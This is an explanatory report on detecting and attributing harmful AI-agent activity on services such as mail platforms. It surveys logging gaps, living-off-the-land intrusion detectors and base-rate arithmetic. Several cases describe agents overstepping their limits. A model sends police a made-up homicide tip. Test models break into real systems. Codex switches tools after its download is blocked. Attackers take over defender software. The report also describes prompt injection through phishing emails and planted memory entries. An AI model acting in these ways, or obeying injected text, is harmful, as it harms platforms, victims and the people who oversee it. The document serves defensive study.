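# Detecting and attributing misuse by AI agents on legitimate platforms

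## What agents do on other people's services, and who sees it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as write text. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that pursue complex goals over long sequences of actions with limited human oversight. It also notes that people now use them widely to write software, conduct business and handle personal chores. Much of this work takes place on services that somebody else owns, such as mail services, shops, banks and code hosts.

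Some agents do harm on other people's services, and dealing with it takes both detection and attribution. Detection means noticing that an action or a session (one continuous run of an agent) is harmful or unauthorised. Attribution means establishing which agent, account, person and intention lie behind it. Both are harder when the service permits every step the agent takes. Human intruders pose the same problem when they use a system's own tools instead of bringing malicious software, which security staff call living off the land.

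### How an agent takes a step

A language model can only produce text, so a separate program has to carry out its actions. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the process. The operator, the person or organisation that sets up and runs the agent, writes a program that sends the model a task and a list of tools, with each tool's name and the inputs it accepts. The model responds with ordinary text or a structured tool call, such as the name "search_mail" and the search term "invoice". The operator's program then runs the search on the mail service and sends the output back to the model in a new request that includes the conversation so far. This repeats until the model returns something other than a tool call, usually a final answer.

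For each tool, the model receives the description the operator wrote and whatever result the operator's program returns, but never the tool's code. A tool labeled "search_mail" could do something else entirely, and the company hosting the model could not tell from its side.

As an exception, Anthropic runs a few tools, including web search, page fetching and code execution, on its own servers, so a website may get a visit from Anthropic's machines and none from the operator's. But Anthropic says the operator's software runs the tools in the vast majority of tool traffic.

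### Who keeps which record

Besides the operator, three parties sit along this chain. The model provider is the company that hosts the model and logs calls to it against an account. The platform is the online service on which the agent acts. A company or public body whose own staff or systems run agents with access to its data is a deploying organisation, and it has logs from its own computers and network. (It is often the operator as well.)

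| Party | What it records | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Potentially everything: instructions, tool code, calls, results | Often any reason to share it; some operators keep no logs |
| Model provider | Prompts, outputs, tool calls, returned results, times, the account | What the tools actually did outside |
| Platform | Requests, network addresses, the app and token, its own user account | The agent's instructions, and the account at the model provider |
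| Deploying organisation | Endpoint logs (programs on its computers), identity logs (sign-ins and permissions), network logs (outgoing connections) | Sessions that run on somebody else's machines |

Mail services show how detailed the platform's record can be. Google's *Gmail log events* lists what an organisation's administrator can search: the type of action, the message's ID and subject line, the network address, a session identifier, and the app that acted. For software that accesses an account with a token, Google's *OAuth log events* adds the name of each API call and the size of the response in bytes, though only customers on certain enterprise, education and identity-management editions get entries for individual calls. Each log has a true-or-false field for actions by an AI agent. The accompanying field for the agent's product so far covers only automations from Workspace Studio,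 Google's own tool, so an outside assistant may appear only as an app name and an ID. Google is better placed to identify its own assistant because it is both the platform and the model provider. Google (2025) announced that Gmail's log would record each time Gemini opens a message for a user and name Gemini as the app.

Microsoft keeps a comparable audit log for its Exchange mail service. It records the ID of each message that a program opens individually, in two-minute batches. But when a desktop copy of Outlook downloads mail in bulk, the log records only the folder, and Microsoft tells investigators to treat everything in that folder as compromised.

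The provider's record is more informative because it contains the instructions, but it does not last long. OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and the verdicts of its automated classifiers for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but keeps material that its classifiers flag for up to two years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. If a victim comes forward after five weeks, an unflagged session may already be gone. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or answers once it has replied. In June 2026 Anthropic largely withdrew that option for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it did so because some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests, which requires keeping them long enough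 to compare.

Deploying organisations can see activity beyond their own machines by using records held by other companies. Their administrators can search the mail platform's logs for their own users. They can also obtain transcripts of sessions that employees ran locally in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company stores these transcripts for six years by default.

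*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers in their requests to services, and that both the companies offering agents and the services receiving the requests keep activity logs for use after an incident. Such logs now exist, but they have no shared identifier to link their entries. A mail service records an action under a user and an app, while the model provider records the call that prompted it under a customer account and a time. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this split the observability gap. It adds that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since they use the same accounts and networks and leave the same traces.

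### Detecting without attributing, and the reverse

In July 2026, monitoring at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its production systems. Staff closed the security hole, rebuilt the affected machines, and reconstructed the intruder's movements from more than 17,000 logged events. They could tell that the intruder was an autonomous agent, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) acknowledged that the company did not know which model was behind it, or whether the model ran at a provider or on the attacker's own hardware. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion well but could not attribute it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agent had used OpenAI models that were under evaluation at the time.

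In a contrasting case from the same month, Anthropic had a Claude model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form, and the model submitted a made-up tip, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts. Submitting a tip is what the form is for. The tip ended up as spam and the department never passed it on for investigation, so it was detected as junk mail but not as the work of an agent. Because Anthropic was both the operator and the model provider, it had everything needed to identify the sender and could later quote the tip word for word, but no one there noticed the submission at the time. Police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder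 tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

### Four ways an agent comes to do harm

Chocron and colleagues sort harmful agents by whether the operator wants the harm. Harm the operator wants is misuse in the strict sense. Their examples include a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code for an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets.

Someone else can take control of an agent even when its operator means no harm. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so a sentence in an email or on a web page can work as a command. This is usually called prompt injection, and it is now used in ordinary crime. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails aimed at human readers and, through hidden instructions, at their AI assistants.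 *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes how phishing messages tricked an email-handling agent into giving up its user's data.

Misconfiguration can cause harm without an attacker. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that swamps another company's service with requests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports a more serious case, in which a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a cybersecurity test environment connected to the internet, and models under test gained unauthorised access to real systems.

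The remaining case is a model that exceeds its task. Chocron and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent whose job is to reduce cancellations. It finds that guilt-inducing messages work and escalates until it is harassing people, although nobody asked it to or tampered with anything.

These categories overlap, and the homicide tip is a borderline case. Anthropic's instructions told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". The tip probably resulted partly from a gap in the configuration and partly from the model doing something that any sensible reader of the instructions would have known to avoid.

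The distinction matters because different causes need different remedies. Closing an account does not clean up a poisoned inbox, for example, and retraining a model does not fix a bad setting. Investigators who rely on logs alone can choose the wrong remedy. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) reports a test on 64 harmful sessions. In every session, an attacker had planted text in the agent's stored memory, but one automated method for finding the cause from the log attributed all 64 to the model. The planted text read like legitimate company policy and no safety classifier had fired, so a misbehaving model was the explanation that best fitted the log. A second method scored 50 per cent, against a baseline of 53.5 per cent for ordinary failures. The attacks were all of one type, chosen because it leaves so little in the session log, so the error rate should not be generalised to other hijackings,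 such as an email with a crude hidden command, which would be easier to spot.

### An invented mailbox

A hypothetical case shows how records of an agent's actions are split across the systems involved. An employee of a mid-sized firm has connected an AI assistant to her work mailbox. The assistant's program runs on her laptop and calls a hosted model under the firm's account. When she connected it, the mail service issued a token (a delegated credential), which is a string of characters that lets software use some of her access rights without knowing her password. One evening, a session opened with that token searches for invoices and copies 4,000 messages to a cloud drive.

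The account holder may have asked her assistant to move her archive. A thief may have stolen her token and be using it to run another agent. Or her own assistant may have been summarising the day's mail when it opened a hostile email containing instructions to collect invoices and send them out.

The mail service sees nearly the same thing each time: a valid token, her user account, the assistant's app ID (which is tied to the token, no matter who holds it), one search, and thousands of reads. The thief's network address and session identifier would differ from hers, and Microsoft's guidance uses such differences to separate an intruder's activity from the owner's. They are weak evidence if the thief connects through a proxy near her office, and they are absent when the assistant is hijacked, because the attacker never signs in. The mail service does hold one item relevant to the hijacking,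 the hostile email, which is in the inbox with all the other messages.

Of the three cases, the hijacking is the easiest for the model provider to recognise. The log shows a request to summarise mail, then a tool result containing text addressed to the assistant, then a run of calls unrelated to summarising. In the archive job, the opening request matches the calls that follow. The same may be true of the theft, since the thief can simply write "move my invoices to my drive". His calls would appear under an account with no link to the firm, perhaps at a different provider. If he uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, no model provider has a log. The model doesn't have to read 4,000 messages in any of the three cases. If the operator's program offers a bulk-copy tool, the provider's record of the whole transfer may be one call and a line reporting success.

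The firm's own logs record the assistant running on the laptop both when it moves the archive and when the hostile email redirects it. They record nothing during the theft, because the session never touches the firm's machines. An administrator can use that absence if she compares the mail service's log with the laptop's and finds 4,000 reads at a time when no program was running on the laptop. The comparison would not help her if the assistant normally ran in a cloud service.

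The identity of the drive's owner would help distinguish moving an archive from stealing one, but not a stolen token from a hijacked assistant. The mail service does not know who owns the drive unless it also runs the drive. The firm may know if the copies left from the laptop and its network logs are detailed enough. The company that runs the drive knows which customer owns it, but sees the activity as a customer uploading invoices.

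## Intrusions that use only permitted tools, and how they are detected

The mail service in the invented mailbox case faces a problem that security staff have long known from human intruders who "live off the land", meaning they use only tools the system already permits. Researchers have spent years building detectors for these intruders. Their results show how well detection can work when the system permits every step, and how much human labour it takes.

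### Living off the land and its neighbours

Intruders who "live off the land" use programs already on a network instead of bringing their own. They can list users, copy files and move between machines with the same programs that administrators use for those jobs. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2024) published guidance on this technique with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. *Living-Off-The-Land Command Detection Using Active Learning* (Ongun, Stokes and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of certutil, a Windows program for managing security certificates that can also download files from the internet and decode them. Intruders can also use remote-control and device-management software that a company has installed for its own administrators.

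Fileless malware is hostile code that runs in a computer's memory without leaving a file on the disk for a scanner to find. It differs from living off the land, in which the attacker may bring no code at all and may leave plenty of files behind, such as copies of databases. The two often appear together, and they overlap when an attacker uses PowerShell, the scripting tool built into Windows, to run a hostile script in memory.

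Attackers also send commands or stolen files through trusted cloud services so that the traffic looks like ordinary business. The program sending the traffic may be malware rather than a permitted tool. CISA and its partners often find networks that allow all traffic from the address ranges of large cloud companies, although anyone can rent an address there. The thief in the mailbox case uses both methods, reading mail through a permitted interface and copying it to a cloud drive.

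### Volt Typhoon

CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, an advisory that accompanies the guidance, covers the best-known case. Volt Typhoon, a group the agencies link to the Chinese state, got into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believe it was preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary spying.

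The group typically got in through a security flaw in a router, firewall or similar internet-facing device, and obtained an administrator's password. With that password it could log in to the domain controller, the server that manages everyone's accounts. It used Windows' own backup functions to copy the account database, and probably used its own machines to crack the passwords. It did very little after that, though at one victim it likely copied the database from three domain controllers over four years, presumably to keep its passwords current.

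Volt Typhoon also studied what normal activity looked like. It searched login records for particular users and periods, and CISA suspects that it sometimes refrained from using stolen passwords outside working hours to avoid triggering alerts. It deleted selected log entries to hide its traces. The group did use some outside software. It ran a well-known password-stealing program in at least one network, and relayed its traffic through small-office and home routers it had infected with malware. But it rarely used malware once inside a victim's network.

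### Why signatures and blocklists fail

Traditional antivirus software recognises a malicious file by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, or by a pattern seen in earlier attacks. Neither method helps when the file is a genuine part of Windows, because it has the same hash on uncompromised machines and carries Microsoft's digital signature. CISA warns that this can mislead defenders into thinking a tool is safe no matter who uses it. Companies that sell endpoint detection software, which watches individual computers for suspicious activity, may make the same assumption. Administrators also ask for exemptions so that the software won't block their work.

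Banning the tools is rarely practical, since administrators and sometimes the operating system depend on them. CISA recommends allowing each tool only for people who need it, and raising an alert when anyone else tries to use it. Its red teams, staff who attack organisations to test their defences, often find the tools available to every user. The restriction would hinder an intruder with an ordinary employee's password much more than one with an administrator's password, which is what Volt Typhoon sought.

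A defender can also make a list of suspicious commands. But Windows accepts several spellings of many commands, and CISA reports that state-sponsored intruders take advantage of this. A shortened command does the same thing but may not match the list.

Intrusions that use only permitted tools are also harder to attribute. *ProblemChild* (Filar and French, 2020) points out that investigators used to identify groups by the custom programs they left behind. An intruder who uses only the operating system's tools leaves no such program.

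### What defenders were missing

CISA's guidance draws on real break-ins and on the agencies' own test attacks, which defenders rarely detected. In many of the tests, the organisation had no baseline, meaning a record of what its users, administrators, programs and network connections normally do. Without one, an analyst who sees an administrator's tool running at three in the morning cannot tell whether this happens every night. To build a baseline, an organisation collects logs for a while and works out which tools each account runs, at what hours, and which machines it contacts. Software can then raise an alert when new activity differs from the record.

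Baselining requires security staff to talk to the IT staff who know why a particular server runs a particular script, but CISA often found the two groups working separately. Someone also has to mark the routine activity of vulnerability scanners and software accounts as expected, because it looks suspicious and otherwise gives analysts too many log entries to review. Baselining can also fail when an intruder stays in a network for years, as Volt Typhoon has, because a baseline recorded during that time treats the intruder's activity as normal.

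Default log settings often leave out much of the detail needed to tell an intruder from an administrator, so CISA advises organisations to turn on more detailed logging, including the text of commands. Some vendors charge extra for detailed logs, and some intrusions show up only in those logs. CISA also recommends sending copies to a separate central store that nobody can alter, because intruders delete local logs.

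### Rules, and which program started which

The simplest detector is a rule that an analyst writes by hand. One such rule, from Filar and French, raises an alert when Word, Excel or PowerPoint starts a command shell or a script program. There is seldom a good reason for a document to do this, and attackers often send documents that do. The rule depends on the combination of a parent process and the child process it starts, because neither would be unusual alone.

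Detection rules run fast but are hard to keep accurate. In *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security*, Momeni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example from their work at Google. An analyst sees a rule firing on a harmless command, notices that a real attack contains a pair of symbols that the harmless command lacks, and changes the rule to require those symbols. This stops the false alarm, but the rule now misses a variant of the attack that works without the symbols.

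Filar and French wanted a detector that learned suspicious relationships from examples. Theirs, ProblemChild, has a classifier that gives each parent-child pair a score *w* between 0 and 1. The score depends on such things as the program names, the command text, the privileges involved, and whether parent and child run under different users. ProblemChild then looks up how common the pair is on the local network, expressed as a fraction *p*, and calculates:

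anomaly score = *w* × (1 − *p*)

If the classifier gives a pair a score of 0.8, the final score is 0.04 when the pair is more common than 95 per cent of others on this network, and 0.76 when it is more common than just 5 per cent. ProblemChild also groups linked processes into clusters and shows the analyst each cluster whose highest score reaches a threshold.

Filar and French used three days of process records from workstations and servers at Endgame, a security company, as harmless examples. They produced the malicious examples by running known attack techniques and some malware. At a threshold of 0.38, the detector mistakenly flagged less than 3 per cent of harmless activity. The main source of false alarms was one administrator's machine, which ran scripts to push out updates and automate other chores.

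In a recorded simulation of an attack by a Chinese group called APT3, ProblemChild reduced 50,000 process events to 40 clusters of about four to six events each. One cluster contained a chain of steps that looked up the current user, network settings, running programs, services and system details. An administrator might do any of these, but together they look like somebody exploring an unfamiliar machine. ProblemChild completely missed remote desktop connections and the creation of a new account, because process events were not the main sign of either.

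This test was fairly easy because the simulation included little ordinary user activity and, as Filar and French admit, the attack was unrealistically loud. They did not run ProblemChild in live use or test it against an attacker trying to evade it.

### Learning from the text of commands

Ongun and colleagues analysed the text of commands for five Windows tools, including certutil, using data from Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint security product. They first converted each command, joined to its parent process's command, into a vector (a list of numbers) that a classifier could use. They trained this step on millions of unlabelled commands so that words used in similar contexts got similar numbers. They also scored each word by how strongly it was associated with known attacks.

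Labelling takes the most effort, because it takes an expert to judge whether a command was malicious. Active learning tries to have the expert label only the most useful examples. In each round, the classifier sorts unlabelled commands into harmless ones and malicious uses of each tool. The system then selects commands whose two most likely classes have almost equal probabilities, since labelling these would help the classifier tell the two apart. It also selects commands that fit poorly even in their most likely class, since these may be a new technique. The expert labels both kinds, and the classifier trains again.

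Starting with ten labelled commands, the system approached its best accuracy in fewer than 30 rounds, or about 160 labels. In a separate test on all 1,987 labelled commands, the classifier caught 96 per cent of the malicious commands on average and wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of the benign ones.

The make-up of both classes limits what the 2 per cent figure shows. The harmless class consisted of 454 commands that hand-written rules had flagged and experts had then cleared. These are difficult examples, which counts in the classifier's favour, but they reveal little about how it would treat the many everyday commands that no rule had flagged. In the malicious class, the words with the highest attack scores included "aptsimulator" and "attackiq", which come from software that companies use to rehearse attacks, so some of the classifier's success came from recognising security drills.

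Ongun and colleagues also had a security analyst label 50 of the selected commands in each of three rounds. The analyst agreed with the classifier on 58 per cent of them in the first round and 73 per cent in the third. The commands were deliberately chosen to be hard, and for one of the five tools even experts struggled to judge intent from the command alone. Ongun and colleagues left attempts at evasion to future work.

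In *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, Stamp (2022) trained a separate classifier for each of 16 Windows tools. The harmless commands came from the client machines of a partner organisation. The malicious ones came from a public catalogue of ways to abuse these tools, and because there were so few, Stamp generated more by interpolating between them. On held-out commands, the classifiers caught 99 per cent of the malicious ones on average, and nearly everything they flagged was malicious. When Stamp ran 83 malicious commands on a virtual machine, Windows Defender detected 8 and the classifiers detected all 83, although some of those commands had been in the training data.

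Stamp then connected the classifiers to a live stream of commands from many clients, which produced far more false alarms than expected. Malicious commands are so rare that even with a very low false-positive rate, most alarms are false. The near-perfect test scores did not reveal this problem because harmless commands made up a much smaller share of the test data than of the real stream. Stamp advised against letting any detector of this kind raise alerts without further filtering.

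### Training on invented attacks

Real malicious commands are scarce, so researchers began to create synthetic ones. In *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) did this for reverse shells, which make the victim's computer connect out to the attacker's and hand over control. At least 30 legitimate Linux programs can open a reverse shell, in many variations. Trizna and colleagues wrote templates of known versions and filled in details such as addresses and file names, partly with values from the network they were defending.

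The harmless commands came from a company network of about 50,000 Linux machines. Trizna and colleagues collected two hours of activity for training and, a month later, another two hours for testing. They reserved 30 per cent of the attack templates for the test. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, their best simple classifier caught 99.94 per cent of the attacks. The same kind of classifier caught only 7 per cent when trained on a single default version of each attack, and a collection of published rules caught 3 per cent.

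The test set had about 235,000 harmless commands, so a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 amounts to two or three false alarms, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The test attacks also came from the same generator as the training attacks, though from different templates.

Trizna and colleagues then tried to evade their own classifiers as an attacker who cannot see the scores would. The best simple classifier still caught at least 93 per cent of malicious commands when they put harmless text in front, but none when they rewrote details of the commands without changing what the commands did. Training on altered commands made both methods ineffective. The original classifier had relied heavily on the full stops in network addresses, while the retrained one gave most weight to signs of the company's ordinary activity. Trizna and colleagues acknowledge that an alteration they hadn't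 thought of might still evade detection.

Momeni and colleagues had a language model write both the malicious and the harmless training examples. For each of three detectors, it produced 10,000 of each kind in about 20 minutes. One detector looks for reverse shells, one for known hacking tools, and one for living off the land more generally. A loose set of rules first flags anything that faintly resembles an attack, and a classifier then discards most of what was flagged. For reverse shells, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for a classifier trained on examples that an expert had collected over several days. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct.

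Google has run this system on tens of thousands of its own machines, so its daily volumes come from real operation:

| Average per day | Reverse shells | Hacking tools | Living off the land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log events | 250 billion | 250 billion | 6 billion |
| Left after the loose rules | 70,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Left after the classifier | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Tickets for an analyst | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

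At 0.15 tickets a day, an analyst gets about one living-off-the-land case a week. The number is low partly because Google's engineers choose how many tickets a day they are willing to investigate and set the classifier's threshold to match. The table is therefore good evidence of how much work the system creates for analysts, but it doesn't measure how many attacks fall below the threshold.

Each investigation also provides new training data, which is given less weight as it ages. To measure the benefit of retraining, Momeni and colleagues ran two versions of the reverse-shell detector over a year of distinct commands. The version retrained daily found 53 real cases and raised 30 false alarms, while the fixed version found 43 and raised 107. Retraining raised the share of correct alerts from under a third to almost two thirds. The comparison could not count attacks that both versions missed.

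This is much stronger evidence about live use than the earlier studies offered, but most of it concerns narrower targets. The long-run results cover September 2023 to May 2025 and exclude the living-off-the-land detector, which was too new. Momeni and colleagues also did not test the system against an attacker who adapts to it.

### A test on Volt Typhoon's own commands

*SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) matched 50 malicious commands from published reports on Volt Typhoon with 50 harmless commands from company logs that used the same tools in a similar form. Several older methods did badly on this test. A classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, was 99 per cent accurate on ordinary validation data but caught only 58 per cent of the Volt Typhoon commands. A simpler method based on word frequencies was almost as accurate on the validation data but caught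 only half of the Volt Typhoon commands.

The accuracy figures made both look better than they were, because about 94 per cent of the commands in the main dataset were harmless. A program that never flagged anything would have been about 94 per cent accurate.

SENTINEL, the new detector, combines BERT with a component that reads individual characters, which helps when an attacker disguises the words. It also compares up to five commands from the same hour and measures how unusual each one is. It caught 94 per cent of the Volt Typhoon commands and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the matching harmless ones. On the ordinary validation data, with the false-positive rate held to 0.1 per cent, it caught 81.8 per cent of malicious commands, compared with 69.7 per cent for BERT alone.

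These are small samples. The validation data had only about 66 malicious commands and around 1,000 harmless ones, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent means one false alarm. Roughly a quarter of the malicious samples in the Volt Typhoon test resembled material from the training data. SENTINEL was 91 per cent accurate against eight standard ways of disguising a command, but Shoeb and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who changes tactics in response, or on the volume of logs that a large company produces.

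### Context, rarity and analysts' time

The parent process is the easiest kind of context to collect, because many systems already log it along with the command. Longer sequences of commands should reveal more. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) lists them as an established signal, because a series of commands can be malicious even when each one looks harmless. But the measured gain is modest so far. Shoeb and colleagues found that removing the part of SENTINEL that compares commands lowered accuracy on the Volt Typhoon set by 2 percentage points, and removing the part that reads characters lowered it by 5.6. SENTINEL compared commands only an hour at a time, though, and Volt Typhoon's steps could be months apart. Ongun and colleagues had left sequences out because storing and analysing them would take more resources.

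Rarity is more useful for correcting a detector's scores than for finding malicious commands on its own. ProblemChild used it to lower the scores of pairs that were common on the local network, which removed false alarms. Used alone, rarity tends to produce false alarms. Gelman and Bergeron report high false-positive rates from that approach in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, and they now use unusual but harmless commands to improve a classifier instead. SENTINEL's measure of unusualness flags about 5 per cent of harmless commands, which would produce thousands of alerts a day in a large company, and it adds at most 0.6 points of accuracy.

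CISA recommends using software to compare each user's activity with that user's own habits. None of these detectors was tested with individual baselines. ProblemChild, for example, measured rarity across the whole network. An individual baseline should catch when an accountant's login is suddenly used to run administrators' tools. It is less likely to catch a patient intruder who has read the login records and works only during the account holder's usual hours.

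A person still has to review the tickets these methods produce. Stamp doubted that the work could ever be fully automated, and argued that analysts should sift through false alarms rather than suppress them and miss real attacks. Google made the opposite choice when it fixed the number of tickets in advance. A company without Google's engineers may not be able to make either approach work. Momeni and colleagues cite a study in which only 10 per cent of participating security operations centres used machine learning to monitor for attacks.

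Language models might take over some of the log reading. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave five leading models the system logs from 51 scenarios, some with simulated attacks and some harmless. Several models were good at finding stolen data. On the other tasks, such as deciding whether an alert was real, they often reported harmless activity as an attack, and larger models were not always better than smaller ones. When the models identified a real attack, their explanations were mostly accurate, which could save an analyst time. Their false alarms tended to come from oddly named files and programs and from large bursts of activity, both of which an administrator's scripts can easily produce. Stronger models have come out since the study.

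## Why malicious agent sessions look like ordinary ones

The rarity of real attacks, which undid Stamp's classifiers on live data, also makes it hard for a platform to pick out malicious agent sessions by their actions. The argument goes like this:

1. The platform permits every action in a malicious session.
2. Honest sessions contain the same actions.
3. Malicious sessions are rare.
4. So a detector that judges actions alone will either miss most of the abuse or bury its users in false alarms.

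"Permits" means only that the system lets the account take the action. The terms of service may still forbid the purpose. Mail services forbid spam, for example, but spammers send it with the same function everyone else uses to send mail.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are right:

share of alarms that are right = (*b* × *t*) / (*b* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

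Here *b* is the base rate (the share of all sessions that are malicious), *t* is the true-positive rate (the share of malicious sessions that the detector flags), and *f* is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless sessions that it flags).

Suppose a platform has 10 million agent sessions a day, and 1 in 100,000 is malicious. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, which is better than SENTINEL's performance on its validation data.

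| | Sessions a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms are correct. At five minutes each, analysts would need about 840 hours to review one day's alarms.

Even if the detector flagged all 100 malicious sessions, the share of correct alarms would still be under 1 per cent. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001 per cent. The platform can achieve this by raising the threshold for an alarm, but the detector would then miss more abuse. If the true-positive rate dropped to 20 per cent, for example, it would miss 80 of the 100 malicious sessions.

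Malicious behaviour is harder to detect when honest users often do the same thing. Trizna and colleagues built a detector that caught nearly every reverse shell at a false-positive rate of 0.001 per cent, but few honest users have any reason to open a reverse shell. Many do search a mailbox for invoices, so it is harder to detect an attacker doing the same.

Axelsson did this calculation in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) for a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions a day, each of which left traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be right.

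Axelsson thought that a security officer would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false. Nobody had tested this in computer security, so the estimate came from research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. Axelsson compared published test results with the required false-positive rate. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had rates at least ten times too high. The best detectors that looked for known attacks came close, though it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests.

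Axelsson acknowledged that the base rate was an assumption and that the result depends on what counts as one event. The definition of an event matters a great deal for agents, because a session can contain dozens of actions. Suppose a detector judges each of a session's 50 actions separately, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent per action and independent errors. Almost 5 per cent of harmless sessions would then contain at least one false alarm. On the imaginary platform, that is about 490,000 sessions a day instead of 10,000.

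Bayes' rule can also take the form of odds, which shows how strong the evidence has to be:

odds after an alarm = odds before it × (*t* / *f*)

Before any alarm, the odds that a session on this platform is malicious are 1 to 99,999. The detector's alarm is 950 times as likely in a malicious session as in a harmless one, so an alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 105. To reach even odds, the alarm would have to be about 100,000 times as likely. So even if malicious sessions look somewhat different from harmless ones, a flagged session is more likely to be harmless as long as no sign is that much more common in malicious sessions.

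### Agents that break the rules

Agents that break into systems often do things that no platform permits. Sophos' *When the attacker is an AI agent* describes the Hugging Face intrusion as familiar work, in which the agent exploited a vulnerability, stole credentials and reused them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that its attacking agents were noisy even though they had instructions to move slowly and blend in with normal traffic. They scanned for open network ports and guessed passwords, and the defending agent noticed them easily.

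Once inside a network, agents can turn to permitted tools without anyone suggesting it. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) set agents running Claude Opus 4.6 against AI defenders on simulated networks. The attackers compromised the company network in all ten experiments. In eight of them, they took over Velociraptor, the defender's software for managing computers, and used it to send commands, although their instructions about how to behave hadn't mentioned this. On a simulated military network, the defenders held out or reached a stalemate in all ten experiments.

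The argument therefore applies best to an operator who, like the mailbox thief, has a valid account or a stolen token and so never has to break in.

### Honest agents that behave like intruders

Detection rules written for human attackers now fire on coding assistants. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of data that the company's security software collected from Windows computers in June 2026. Among hits on rules that block an action, 56 per cent, counted by number of machines, involved access to stored credentials. Many came from a rule against decrypting the credentials saved in a browser. GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, decrypts them when it automates a browser session. Sophos considered the activity almost certainly harmless but thought the rule should have fired.

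In another case, OpenAI's coding agent Codex tried to download Python from its official website. It used certutil, a Windows program that intruders often use, and the security software blocked the attempt. The agent tried several variations and then switched to bitsadmin, another Windows program that intruders favour, but the software blocked that too. Sophos notes that changing tools after a failure once distinguished a live attacker from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

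These data cover one week at one company, and they show which rules fired but not what share of harmless sessions triggered them. Sophos says the shift is "not large yet". But even a modest rise in false positives would matter. If harmless agents raised the false-positive rate on the imaginary platform from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, only about one alarm in 530 would point to real misuse.

### How rare malicious sessions are

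The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and counts from decoy servers can't replace it. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes a honeypot (a decoy computer set up to attract intruders) built to detect AI agents among them. According to Dropzone AI, a security company, the honeypot logged more than 12.4 million interactions after its launch in October 2024 and confirmed three agents. Those figures are old, and they count agents among attackers, so a platform can't use them to estimate how many agents are attackers.

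The base rate also differs between groups of sessions on the same platform. Suppose the platform looks only at sessions opened with tokens it knows have leaked, and 100 of the 10,000 such sessions each day are malicious. The detector from the worked example would flag 95 malicious sessions and about 10 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be correct, even though its error rates haven't changed.

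This makes it worth searching for suspicious groups before judging individual sessions. But the search only helps detect abuse within those groups, and an attacker whose account has a clean history may not belong to one.

### Sequences, decoys and cheap checks

A detector can do better by looking at several actions together. If three signs are each 50 times as common in malicious sessions and occur independently, the combination is 125,000 times as common, which would be enough for even odds in the worked example. But actions that belong to the same job don't occur independently. An assistant that moves an archive will search, read thousands of messages and upload them, and a thief's agent does the same things in the same order.

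Examining a sequence of actions helps detect misuse more when no single legitimate purpose would explain all the steps. Vectra AI's *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* says that the individual anomalies in that intrusion were just noise, and that the company detected the attack by connecting them.

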